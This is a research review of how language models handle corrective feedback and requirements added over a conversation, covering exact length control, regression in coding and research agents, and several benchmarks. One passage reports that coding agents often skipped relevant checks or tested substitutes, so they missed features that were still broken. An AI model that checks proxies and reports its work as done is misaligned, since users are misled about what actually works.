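Zhang and colleagues also found that errors became harder to correct over time. In the first round after a mistake, a new conclusion about the same rule was wrong about 65% to 70% of the time, and by the fifth round this was close to 100%. They interpret this as models getting locked into an error. But the same selection that flattens an improvement curve would also produce this rise, because the easy errors are gone by the fifth round, leaving the hardest ones.

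### Copying, confidence or missing skill

Copying is the best-supported explanation for small models, where Gumaan measured it directly and found that it outweighed the error message. The evidence is weaker for large models. In Jiang and colleagues' labels, Claude 3.7 resisted feedback about as often with extended thinking as without it. If thinking removes the influence of earlier mistakes in Claude as it did in Qwen3, most of the remaining resistance must have another cause.

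Confidence in the wrong answer best fits the multiple-choice results. The model keeps picking the same option even though it is able to pick any of the other three. Copying could also contribute, since each failed round adds another mention of the wrong option to the prompt. Sampling answers before and after the feedback, with and without the earlier attempts in the prompt, would separate the two explanations.

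The most natural explanation for the errors in base-16 multiplication is that the models lack the skill. The explanations left the intermediate products visible, so much of the remaining work was addition, but no solver got above 20%. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar limit with puzzles that require planning. Llama 3.1 8B solved none, whatever feedback it got, while GPT-5 with thinking solved 68% in its best set-up. But with one style of prompt, GPT-5's results got steadily worse as the feedback became more informative.

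When models repeatedly fail to meet a requirement on a response, the cause is probably mostly missing skill, at least for strong models. The best models on RefineBench come close to perfect with guided feedback, which they couldn't do if they generally resisted correction. Their remaining failures are more likely to involve requirements such as writing exactly seven words per comment, where even a precise correction doesn't give the model the skill it lacks.

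Comparing the responses across rounds could help test this, because each cause should produce a different pattern of errors. A model that copies will return the same faulty comment word for word. A model that is confident in a wrong reading of the rule, for example that "7 characters" means letters, will write new comments that all break the rule in the same way. A model that can't count reliably will miss the required length by different amounts, for example by writing six words in one round and eight in the next. Pass rates don't show these differences, so the test requires saved responses from every round.

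## Which requirements stay unmet, and does fixing one break another?

If missing skill causes most of the failures that remain after correction, those failures should cluster in a few types of requirement. They do on the 2025 version of Meeseeks, where Wang and colleagues broke down the third-round results of 11 models by type. The table gives, by type, the lowest and highest share of requirements that any model met.

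| Type of requirement | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | 96.3% | 100% |
| Theme | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| Number of items | 86.3% | 96.9% |
| Style | 77.8% | 97.2% |
| Following the right instruction despite distraction | 49.9% | 87.3% |
| Word count | 48.9% | 81.3% |
| Language mixing | 44.4% | 66.7% |

In some distraction tasks, models had to refine a long instruction but often carried it out instead. The language rules require things like equal amounts of Chinese and English, or English nouns in a Chinese text. The scores for these rules are based on little data. All 11 are multiples of 1/36, so the category probably has 36 requirements, and the best model met only eight more than the worst.

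Word counts seem to affect the overall result most. Ranking the models by word-count accuracy gives almost the same order as ranking them by utility rate. Only two versions of DeepSeek-V3 swap places, and they are 0.3 points apart on both measures. Each model's utility rate is also only 1 to 10 points below its word-count accuracy. One would expect this if most tasks had a length requirement and models usually met it last. These results fit the idea that exact length requirements lower scores on Meeseeks, while RefineBench mostly tests content. They don't prove it, because models that are good at length tend to be good at other detailed requirements too.

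Wang and colleagues see no significant advantage for reasoning models on word counts, though reasoning models other than DeepSeek-R1 have the top three scores in their table. In one case, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included "Steamed Bass Fish" as a valid three-word name for a dish, but its answer was "Steamed Fish".

### Why exact length is hard

A language model writes one token at a time, and a token may be a whole word or only part of one. The model keeps no running total of words, so before each token it has to work out the count from the text so far. It also has to plan ahead, because a seven-word comment needs a sentence that ends naturally on the seventh word. After "Your mom must be so", two words are left, and the model can't take back a word that leads to a longer ending.

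There is a theoretical reason to expect models to struggle with length requirements. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites a proof that a transformer, the design behind most language models, can't count without limit if it has a fixed number of layers. Writing out intermediate steps eases this limitation because the model can read each step back as text. The paper therefore has the model write countdown markers as it generates, so that it can read the current count from its own output.

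This may be why models on Meeseeks do much better at producing the right number of items than the right number of words. When a model numbers the comments in a list, it writes a running count into the text, so it can use "31." to number the next comment correctly if the list is correct so far. It has no such count for words because the words in a sentence aren't normally numbered.

Models also tend to control length poorly when they track it poorly. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026), three small open models estimated the length of their own texts, and their errors grew as the texts got longer. Llama 3.1 8B estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts, and it also kept to word limits better than to token limits. *Length Value Model* (2026) tested exact targets between 32 and 1,024 tokens, and even closed commercial models missed them by 66% to 135% on average.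 This is a harsher test than a word limit, and few users count in tokens.

### Exact counts in 2026

Newer models still often miss exact word counts when they answer directly. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave models 100 simple requests, each with the instruction to answer in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The 11 models in their main analysis succeeded 49.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best at 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off reached 62.7%.

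Wrong answers missed the requested word count by only about 1.4 words on average. The average error across all answers, including correct ones, was 0.71 words. Six of the models also did the tasks with a range of 8 to 12 words instead of an exact number. They succeeded 89.4% of the time, compared with 47% for exact counts.

Whether a model meets a length rule depends heavily on the rule's wording as well as the model's skill. Average success fell from 49.5% to 28.9% when the rule was worded as "Avoid using any number of words other than N", which sets the same target. Claude Opus 4.8 barely suffered from that wording, but in a further test, moving the number to the end of the sentence cut its success from 80.7% to 35.7%. A model that can hit a count under one wording presumably can under another, so some length failures must come from how it processes the instruction. A correction also restates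 the rule in new words, as Meeseeks does with its range of [7, 7], and this could help or hurt for the same reason.

The strongest models do much better when they can reason before answering. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) tested seven models on prompts with requirements for nested parts of a response, such as one field in a data file.

| Model | Exact word count | Exact character count |
|---|---|---|
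| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, high reasoning effort | 87.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.6% | 77.8% |
| Four other models | 37% to 49% | 24% to 32% |

Reasoning would explain much of GPT-5.5's result, since a reasoning model can draft a sentence, number its words and adjust it before answering. But DeepSeek-R1 also reasons, and it scored 37% on word counts. The rates are probably somewhat too high, because they seem to exclude responses in which the program couldn't find the relevant part.

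Exact character counts were harder than exact word counts for every model. Mao and Chen suggest that models get less training on character counts because IFEval checks word counts but not exact character counts. Tokenization may also contribute, since the model doesn't receive a word's letters directly when the word is a single token.

An upper limit is easier to meet than an exact count, because a model that counts badly can leave a margin. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which tests planning, GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words when the cap was 3,000, and never exceeded the cap in 50 briefs at medium effort. Claude Fable 5.1 exceeded it in 39 of 50, so models apparently don't leave a margin automatically.

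Other weak spots differ from model to model. *LIFT* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested scored near the maximum on document structure, content and the number of emojis. Scores varied most on lists, tables, code snippets and letter case. For example, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 on code snippets, while three other frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

The difficult types may all require the model to keep track of something for the whole length of the text. Vasileva gave partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so a text with 48 words instead of 50 failed but scored about 0.96. Pass rates generally fall as a task gains requirements, as Xu and colleagues also found. In Vasileva's tests, they tended to fall fastest for the types with many near misses, which suggests that the models understood these rules but couldn't keep following them while writing. Relative to their original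 levels, pass rates fell twice as much per added requirement for rules about structure as for rules about word choice. They held up well for simple decisions, such as including a given word.

### Two requirements that compete

Suppose a user asks for a product description of exactly 12 words that includes "waterproof". The model writes, "This light jacket folds into its own pocket and keeps you warm." The length is right, but the keyword is missing. After feedback about the keyword, the obvious fix is to insert it before "jacket", but that makes 13 words. If the model then responds to feedback about the length by cutting "waterproof", the keyword is missing again.

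Replacing "light" with "waterproof" would have met both requirements. To find that fix, the model has to preserve the word count while responding to feedback that mentions only the keyword. Meeseeks feedback leaves out requirements that passed, so the length rule appears only in the original prompt.

Each of the two requirements limits how the other can be met, but they don't contradict each other. Mao and Chen's software calculates the range of allowed lengths when it generates prompts. A headline that must include "report" and "policy" needs at least 13 characters, counting the space between them, so with a cap of 60 it can be 13 to 60 characters long. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the software rejects the combination.

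### Coding agents that break working features

Regression, in which a requirement passes in one round and fails in a later one, is easiest to measure in software, because the same tests can run after every change. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models as coding agents, which edit files and run commands by themselves. Each of the 61 tasks starts with an existing software project and one request, and later stages add more requests. When the agent's code fails a stage's tests, the agent gets a report of the failure and at most two attempts to correct it. The tests cover everything requested so far and everything the software could do before the task began.

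Only 15.4% of the failed stages became fully correct within the two revisions. Another stated requirement was unmet after 20.9% of successful individual repairs, but that requirement may have broken during an edit or may never have worked. Of the requirements that had passed and were tested again later, 11.4% failed a later check, which is a direct measure of regression.

Corrections still helped. The agents met every requirement in 64.1% of tasks when they received failure reports, compared with 51.6% when they didn't. Work left unfinished at one stage can be completed at a later one, which may be why the final results look better than the repair rate.

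Repairing failures and preserving working features are separate abilities. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash both completed 70.5% of tasks, but V4 repaired about twice the share of failed stages, while V4.1 kept more of its working features intact. Grok 4.6 had the highest repair rate and the lowest retention rate. The repair and retention rates set the plateau in the two-state model.

Many agents also failed to notice that something was still broken. In 75.3% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute for it. For example, one agent tested an internal merging routine, but that test could pass while the live program still used the old behaviour.

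A rising total score can hide repairs that break other features. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026), teams of agents built web applications over three rounds and received a list of failures after each. The score rose in 82% of the steps from one round to the next, and 94.7% of runs ended above their first score. But in one run of a messaging app, the third round fixed profile editing and some documentation but broke user search, friend requests, message sending and several group functions. The score dropped from 80.9 to 66.0 out of 100. Some drops happened because a round ran out of time with the code half finished, rather than because a repair broke something.

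### Research reports that start again

Regression is worse when a system rewrites everything. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. They ran GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 50 research questions, and a judge model checked each report against a list of criteria.

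A separate model looked for patterns in what the report had covered and missed, then gave advice about the research, such as using a company's quarterly filings instead of annual totals. This feedback didn't name the failed criteria. The table shows the share of criteria met by two of the agents.

| Criteria | GPT-4.1, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
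|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 43.3% | 54.1% | 50.9% | 57.8% | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Breadth and depth | 52.4% | 73.3% | 66.7% | 66.9% | 81.2% | 86.4% |
| Citations | 62.0% | 70.0% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 80.2% | 83.7% |
| Presentation | 71.0% | 72.2% | 69.5% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 73.8% |

Breadth and depth improved most in round 2, followed by factual accuracy. Presentation hardly changed for GPT-4.1 and got worse for DeepSeek, as expected, because the feedback deliberately left it out. In round 3, GPT-4.1 got worse on all four kinds of criteria, with the largest drop in breadth and depth, where it had gained most. DeepSeek continued to improve. GPT-4.1 mini got worse on breadth and depth but improved on the other three.

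The numbers of criteria that GPT-4.1 fixed and broke show what went wrong. For round 2, these numbers can be calculated from the published rates and net change.

| Revision by GPT-4.1 | Unmet criteria fixed | Met criteria broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | 374 of 1,014 (37%) | 166 of 984 (17%) | +208 |
| Round 3 | 219 of 806 (27%) | 281 of 1,192 (24%) | −62 |

As the two-state model predicts, a better draft has more met criteria to break and fewer unmet ones to fix. If GPT-4.1 had kept its round 2 rates, it would have fixed 297 criteria in round 3 and broken 201, for a net gain of 96. The better starting point accounts for more than half of the drop in net gain from round 2, but the actual net loss of 62 also required both rates to get worse. The repair rate probably fell because the easier criteria had already been fixed. The breakage rate may have risen because some of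 the newly met criteria depended on a lucky search that the agent didn't repeat.

Individual tasks show a similar pattern. The GPT-4.1 reports that improved in round 3 had averaged 44.7 points out of 100 in round 2, and those that didn't had averaged 66.2. Some of this difference would appear by chance, because a report that scores unusually well partly through luck will tend to score lower on the next attempt, regardless of the feedback's quality.

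The software around the models plans, searches and writes the whole report again in every round. GPT-4.1's third report kept 27% of the web sources from its second and only 1.8% of the five-word sequences, and the model broke 24% of the criteria it had met. DeepSeek kept 54% of the sources and 27% of the sequences, and it broke 9% of the criteria. GPT-4.1 mini fell between them on all three measures. Three models are too few to establish a cause, but a criterion is clearly at risk when the text that met it disappears.

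For example, in a report on the finances of the exchange operator CME Group, the feedback led GPT-4.1 to find a correct quarterly cash-flow figure that it had missed. In the same revision, it changed a correct net income figure to a wrong one and dropped a $500 million debt from the list.

When GPT-4.1 revised its first report with only a general request to improve it, it broke 15% of the criteria it had met, close to the 17% it broke after feedback. It fixed 16% of the unmet ones, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Feedback more than doubled the fixes but did not reduce the losses. Sabharwal and colleagues describe similar losses in an earlier study, whose feedback did name individual failed criteria.

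### A requirement that survived every revision

Rewriting doesn't always cause regression. Sato (2026), in *Repair as Representational Work*, ran a small experiment after finding public accounts by people who had built software with AI and seen earlier corrections disappear. Some blamed the losses on the model regenerating whole files.

Sato asked Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT 5.5 for a short shopping-cart program, then told them to store all amounts of money as whole cents. Next he asked for an unrelated function that lists the three most expensive items. Finally, he asked for the complete program to check whether it still followed the rule about cents.

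The rule held in all 15 trials that Sato could judge. In seven of them, the model had rewritten the whole program while adding the new function. In ten more trials, Sato replaced the unrelated request with an instruction to reorganise the program, and the rule held in all eight he could judge. He could not judge the other trials in either set, in some cases because the model had never followed the rule, and in two because it only stated that the rule still held without showing the code.

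With only 15 trials, a loss rate as high as 18% could plausibly have gone unnoticed, and in the eight trials with reorganisation, a rate as high as 31% could have. If the true rate were the 11.4% that Feng and colleagues measured, 15 trials without a loss would happen about one time in six, so the two studies don't conflict. If it were the 24% that GPT-4.1 lost in its third research report, 15 trials without a loss would happen only about one time in 57.

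The set-up also made it easier for the model to keep following the rule. The programs were 40 to 100 lines long, the conversation had four turns, and the rule was given in a separate message. In the public accounts, people often worked on many files at once, and their corrections had sometimes been in place for tens or hundreds of turns before the model stopped following them.

The type of requirement probably also helped. Once a program stores money in cents, the rule is visible in the code wherever a price appears, so a model that copies its earlier code can follow the rule without referring back to the instruction. The rule also doesn't conflict with listing the most expensive items. An exact word count has neither advantage, because the total isn't written anywhere in the text and every inserted word changes it. Repeating Sato's trials with a short text and a word limit would show how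 much the result depends on the type of requirement.

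## What happens when requirements are added during the conversation?

In Sato's shopping-cart trials, the model had to keep following the rule about cents after the user asked for something else. Nobody reminded the model of the rule or told it whether it was still complying, as is often the case in ordinary conversations.

When a user corrects a response, they name the requirement that failed, so the model reads it again just before it writes. When a user instead adds requirements over several messages, the latest message may not mention any of the earlier ones. The model then has to work out from the whole conversation which requirements still apply, accounting for any the user has changed or withdrawn.

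### Early benchmarks and current scores

Multi-IF (He and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval prompts to three turns in eight languages. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model's score on it fell from 87.7% on the first turn to 70.7% on the third. Each turn adds requirements, so the drop could come from the longer conversation or from the larger number of requirements.

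Scale AI's *MultiChallenge*, from 2025, tests whether models keep to instructions from the first message, use details the user mentioned in passing, edit a text repeatedly without losing track of versions, and stay consistent with their own earlier replies. The annotators kept an example only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it, so early scores were low by design, and every leading model scored under 50%. When Scale AI updated the leaderboard in February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led with 65.7%. GPT-5.1 scored 63.4% with thinking and 51.2% without. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with maximum thinking (37.2%) than without thinking (56.0%), and the leaderboard includes no explanation for this.

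The conversations in Hy-MultiTurn itself are much longer, at 12 to 76 turns, and are in Chinese. In one, the user mentions cat hair on the couch and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers for the home. A model that recommends lilies fails, because they are toxic to cats. GPT-5.5 did best of 22 model configurations, but only 41.1% of its responses met every requirement.

### ComplexIF: up to ten turns

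Xu and colleagues designed ComplexIF so that they could vary the number of requirements and the number of turns independently. They built each program-checked task in five steps:

- A language model takes a real request and strips out every requirement on the form of the answer, which leaves only a topic.
- The software draws one to three requirements from 54 types, each with its own checking program. The types come from IFBench, a harder successor to IFEval.
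- A simulated user plans 4 to 10 messages about the topic, and a language model works the requirements into them. The first requirement always goes into the opening message. If the rewording changes a number or a quoted phrase, the software discards the task.
- GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 plays the assistant, while the simulated user adapts its messages to the replies.
- The same strong model writes up to eight final responses, and the task stays in the benchmark only if at least one of them meets every requirement.

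In one of the 1,245 tasks, the user asks for a poem in which an explanation follows each quoted word. Two messages later, the user adds that each sentence must begin with the word that ended the previous one. In the final message, the user asks only for a more timeless and elegant version. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the first rule and almost followed the second, but one of its sentences ends with "sea" and the next begins with "Sea-light". Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both rules.

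The eight-try filter removes tasks with contradictory requirements, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong model can solve the rest reliably. A task that the strong model solves only one time in ten has a 57% chance of passing the filter. This helps explain why Opus 4.6, which generated some of the tasks, got only 31.5% fully right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models, with 48.4%.

The table shows how the task-level pass rate changes with the number of requirements.

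| Model | One requirement | Two | Three | Share of one-requirement rate kept at three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.3% | 42.5% | 31.6% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 27.6% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.6% | 20.8% | 12.1% | 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 16.4% | 9.8% | 4.2% | 26% |
| Average of 14 models | 33.4% | 20.5% | 12.5% | 37% |

Only the two Gemini models keep about half of their single-requirement rate, and most of the others keep about a third.

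Adding requirements, however, does not make each one harder to meet. On average, models met between 33% and 40% of individual requirements whether a task had one, two or three. Task-level rates fall because each added requirement is another chance to miss something. The filter may hide some added difficulty, though. It keeps a three-requirement task only if the strong model met all three together at least once, which favours easy requirements and compatible combinations.

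Xu and colleagues found no sign that longer conversations were harder. Between 4 and 10 turns, each extra turn was associated with a 0.53 percentage point increase in the share of tasks solved (standard error 0.46), so the true effect could easily be zero. Models also met requirements given in the opening message as often as those given just before the final response.

Turning on reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0% to 28.0%. By comparison, going from the 4B version of Qwen3.5 to the 27B version without reasoning added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened the average response from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. The main ranking therefore favors the commercial models, which ran with reasoning on while nearly all of the open ones ran with it off. Qwen3.5 27B would have ranked second with reasoning on.

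A separate set of 1,471 tasks has requirements such as a persona or an audience. Language models check most of these requirements, and their strictness affects the scores. The tested models met 90.6% of individual requirements, but each task has about seven, and even the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got only 76.5% of tasks fully right. In one task, the instructions before the first message limit the model's knowledge of social media trends to early 2023 and require it to admit this if asked about later ones. When the user asked four exchanges later which hashtags were popular in June 2024, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the question instead of admitting the limit.

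### SEQUOR: fifty turns

In *SEQUOR* (May 2026), Canaverde, Alves and colleagues tested what happens over 50 turns. They collected 1,446 requirements from real conversations, such as being snarky or never using the word "and". They used language models to help remove requirements that suit only a few tasks, that models meet without being asked, or that judges disagree about.

A simulated user with a particular job and lifestyle asks 50 questions over a day. Every question needs a new answer, and the model never revises an old one or gets feedback. A judge model checks each response against all the requirements in force at that point, and accuracy at a given turn is the share of conversations in which the response meets all of them.

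The same questions appear under several arrangements of requirements. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from turn 1 to turn 50.

| Requirements in force | Average of 11 models | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One throughout | −26.1 | −10.5 |
| Three throughout | −37.5 | −24.4 |
| One, replaced every ten turns | −22.7 | −11.5 |
| One, then two from turn 11 and three from turn 21 | −65.4 | −40.0 |
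| Added or replaced at random | −27.2 | −9.0 |

All 11 models lost accuracy in every arrangement. The largest drop came in the arrangement that starts with one requirement and ends with three, where accuracy would fall even if conversation length had no effect. Accuracy levels are therefore more informative than the drops. Once the third requirement arrives, models do worse than when they had all three from the start, which suggests that requirements are harder to follow when they are added one at a time.

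Some of the decline may be an artefact of dropped messages. When a conversation exceeded the amount of text a model can take in, the software removed the oldest messages, and a requirement from the opening message could be lost. GPT-OSS 120B is the model most likely to have been affected, because its conversations with one lasting requirement averaged 95,000 tokens and varied widely in length. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite can take in over a million tokens and its conversations averaged 34,000 in the same arrangement, so missing text can't explain its decline.

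### Do ComplexIF and SEQUOR conflict?

ComplexIF finds no effect of conversation length, while SEQUOR finds that accuracy declines steadily as the conversation gets longer. A growing number of requirements can't explain the difference, because accuracy in SEQUOR falls even when a single requirement applies throughout.

ComplexIF scores only the last response, while SEQUOR scores all of them. This difference also matters little, because SEQUOR's accuracy at turn 50 depends only on the 50th response.

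The range of lengths explains more. With one lasting requirement, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost about 0.2 points per turn. ComplexIF's margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.4 points per turn to a gain of 1.4, so a decline that slow could easily go undetected. The average loss in SEQUOR was about 0.5 points per turn, slightly outside the margin, but ComplexIF pass rates are low, so the same proportional loss would be fewer points.

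The results from the arrangement with replacements are harder to reconcile with ComplexIF. Each time the user replaced the requirement, accuracy returned to about its level at turn 1, even at turn 41. By turn 50, nine turns after the last replacement, it was 23 points below that level on average, a much faster loss than ComplexIF allows for over a similar number of turns. The recovery at turn 41 also shows that a long conversation doesn't stop a model from following a requirement it has just received. Accuracy seems to depend on how much text has come since the requirement, and perhaps on what that text contains.

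The two benchmarks give the tested model very different histories. In ComplexIF, a strong model wrote the earlier replies. Only its final response had to pass the checks, but in the poem example its earlier replies also follow the rules, so the tested model has good examples to imitate. In SEQUOR, the history consists of the tested model's own replies, including any that broke the requirement. After a requirement is replaced, the history also contains many replies written under older rules. In experiments by Gumaan and by Nam and colleagues, models repeated errors from earlier in the text, which suggests that one lapse in such a history could lead to more.

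Hy-MultiTurn offers some support for this explanation. Ye and colleagues found that earlier replies helped models remember a detail mentioned in passing. But when values such as prices changed repeatedly, models did better when they saw only the user's messages, because their own replies kept the outdated values in the context. Running SEQUOR with a history of replies that follow every rule would test the explanation directly. The models differ too, since SEQUOR mostly used older and smaller ones, such as Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3.

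### EvolIF: until the user gives up

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user adds, changes and removes requirements, moves to new topics and returns to old ones. Most benchmarks fix the number of turns in advance, but in EvolIF the conversation continues until three responses in a row each miss at least one current requirement.

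The 150 conversations use topics from IFEval and 12 groups of requirements. Two requirements from the same group would contradict each other, such as all capitals and all lower case, so the software keeps at most one per group active at a time. GPT-4.1 judges the emotion, style and age group requirements, and programs check the other nine groups.

| Model | Turns before the user gives up | Fully correct responses | Longest correct streak | Recovery rate |
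|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 14.1 | 8.8 | 29.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.4 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 27.5% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 19.1% |

The recovery rate is the share of failed responses that are followed by a fully correct one, and it is below 30% for all ten models. The model gets no feedback after a failure and the next message asks for something new, so this rate differs from the repair rate in a correction loop. Jia and colleagues also compute the rate for each conversation and then average the results, which makes it look worse. A conversation whose only failures are its final three responses counts as zero, however many correct responses came before.

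Even so, failures clearly bunch together. If each response failed independently with probability $f$, a conversation would last on average

$$\frac{f^{-3} - 1}{1 - f}$$

turns before three failures in a row. GPT-5 failed on 27% of its responses, which gives about 68 turns, but its conversations lasted only 19.

One probable reason is that a difficult requirement stays in force until the simulated user changes it, drops it or moves to another topic. Using a keyword an exact number of times was the hardest type, with an average pass rate of 36%. GPT-5 did this correctly 91% of the time and Grok 4 Fast only 9%, so Grok will probably keep failing as long as the requirement applies. Requirements may also become harder to meet together as more are added.

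Many conversations in EvolIF end around turns 4 and 11, which Jia and colleagues take as evidence of a shared limit on how much complexity models can handle. A simpler explanation for the early endings is that no conversation can end before its third failure, so all those that go wrong from the start end together at that point. The later endings could reflect a real limit, but EvolIF can't separate the effect of more turns from that of more requirements, because both can grow during a conversation.

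### One request in several pieces

Users also leave out details at first and supply them later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested this by splitting complete requests into pieces. One request is a school mathematics problem in which Jay needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will take before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user then gives the other facts in later messages, at most one per message.

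Laban and colleagues ran 15 models on 600 requests in six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries. Each model got every request ten times in each of three forms: the original, a reworded version split into a list of pieces in one message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. Models kept 95% of their original score when they got the list, so the rewording did little harm. They kept only 61% when the pieces were spread over a conversation, an average drop of 39%.

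Scores fell even though the conversation gave a model several chances to answer. If an early answer happened to be right, the conversation ended and the model got full credit. GPT-4.1 fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on programming and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

The ten repetitions make it possible to ask whether models had lost the ability to do the tasks or had become less reliable. If $S$ is the set of ten scores for one request, ability (which the paper calls aptitude) and unreliability are

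$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Ability is roughly how well a model does on its good runs, and unreliability is the gap between its good and bad runs. In conversation, ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. Models could often still do the task, but their success depended much more on luck. When the same request was repeated, good and bad runs were about 50 points apart.

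Laban and colleagues trace much of this to early answers. A model that doesn't have all the facts fills the gaps with guesses, proposes a full solution, and then builds on that solution even after the user supplies the missing facts. Models also give more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between.

Splitting a request into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, going from two pieces to eight made little further difference. ComplexIF might not reveal such a loss, because its shortest conversations already have four turns. Seven open models also took the single-message IFBench test, and all of them scored 5 to 14 points lower on ComplexIF, even on tasks with one requirement. The two tests have different mixes of requirements, so this only hints that moving from one message to a conversation lowers scores.

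Newer models still have some of the problem. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.1, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 in conversations where the user reveals details late, revises them or changes the task. The largest losses, such as DeepSeek V3.2's on database queries, were about 30% of the single-turn score. On software repair tasks, GPT-5.1 and other agents often used all 100 of their allowed tool calls. Because users in these conversations also change their minds, the study isn't an exact replication, and its figures can't show how much models have improved since 2025.

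### What carries over to correction rounds

The number of requirements has the dominant effect in ComplexIF and contributes to the largest drop in SEQUOR. Having more requirements also makes the first answer in a correction loop harder. But their number normally stays the same from round to round, so it can't explain why later rounds stop helping.

The growing history could still hurt performance. In a further test by Laban and colleagues, the user ended the conversation with a message that repeated every piece of the request. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on four of the tasks, compared with 90.9% when its only message was a list of the pieces. The last message held all the information both times, so the earlier conversation must have lowered its score by about 14 points. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the user had not told it that its earlier answers were wrong.

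Telling a model what its answer lacks seems to help a lot. RefineBench also withholds some of its requirements until after the first answer, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 94.7% there with guided refinement. In the split conversations, it kept only about 65% of its single-turn score. The tasks differ, but RefineBench also lists everything the answer lacks in one message, and the model works from its latest answer instead of a growing conversation.

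If Meeseeks gives the model the whole conversation, as ordinary chat software does, the risk that the model stops following earlier requirements is higher in later rounds. Feedback restates the failed requirements, and SEQUOR's results with replaced requirements suggest that models follow a newly stated requirement about as well late in a conversation as at the start. But the feedback omits the requirements that passed, so by round 20 they appear only in a prompt from 19 exchanges earlier. With three lasting requirements, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 24 points over SEQUOR's 50 turns, which would be about 9 points by round 20 if the decline were steady.

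The loss is probably smaller in correction rounds than in SEQUOR, at least for a model that edits its last answer instead of starting again. Each SEQUOR turn has a new question, so the model has to apply every rule again, while a model revising a list of comments can copy the ones that already passed. Forgetting might therefore account for a few points of the shortfall on Meeseeks, but it is unlikely to be the main cause for strong models.

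## What raises the level that models reach?

In the two-state model, the repair rate and the retention rate set the level that a language model eventually reaches. A better first answer helps it reach that level in fewer rounds but doesn't raise the level. Few remedies change only one of these three factors, so it matters which of them a reported gain comes from.

### Checking requirements one at a time

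On RefineBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro's main difficulty was finding the gaps in its own answer. One remedy is to split the request into a list of requirements and check the answer against each one. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) does this in a loop. The model answers the request and lists its requirements, and a verifier checks whether the answer meets them. If it doesn't, the model gets the request, its last answer and feedback naming the unmet requirements, and writes a new answer. The loop stops when the answer meets every requirement or after ten rewrites.

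They tested the loop with Mistral 7B, a small open model, on IFEval and on RealInstruct, a set of 302 requests that real users had sent to chatbots. The baseline was a single answer to a prompt that included a reminder to follow all the constraints. The table shows the share of tasks each method got fully right.

| Who lists the requirements | Who checks them | RealInstruct | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
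| (no revision) | – | 76.8% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 75.2% | 60.1% |
| Mistral | Mistral, trained as a judge | 80.5% | 60.8% |
| the benchmark | Mistral | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| the benchmark | Mistral, trained as a judge | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| the benchmark | GPT-4 | – | 68.2% |
| the benchmark | the benchmark's own scorer | 93.7% | 80.4% |

Splitting the request did not help when Mistral did all the checking itself. On answers with human labels, Mistral's F1 score for spotting unmet requirements was only 22, compared with 66 for GPT-4 Turbo. F1 counts both misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 100. Training Mistral on GPT-4 Turbo's judgements raised its score to 40, and the loop then began to help.

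Checking each requirement separately makes a good judge better. GPT-4 Turbo scored 49 when it reasoned about all the requirements together and 66 when it took them one at a time. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) notes that a model that can see the whole list of requirements may judge others even when the prompt asks about only one. It also says the loop should check the main task, because revisions can otherwise distort the content.

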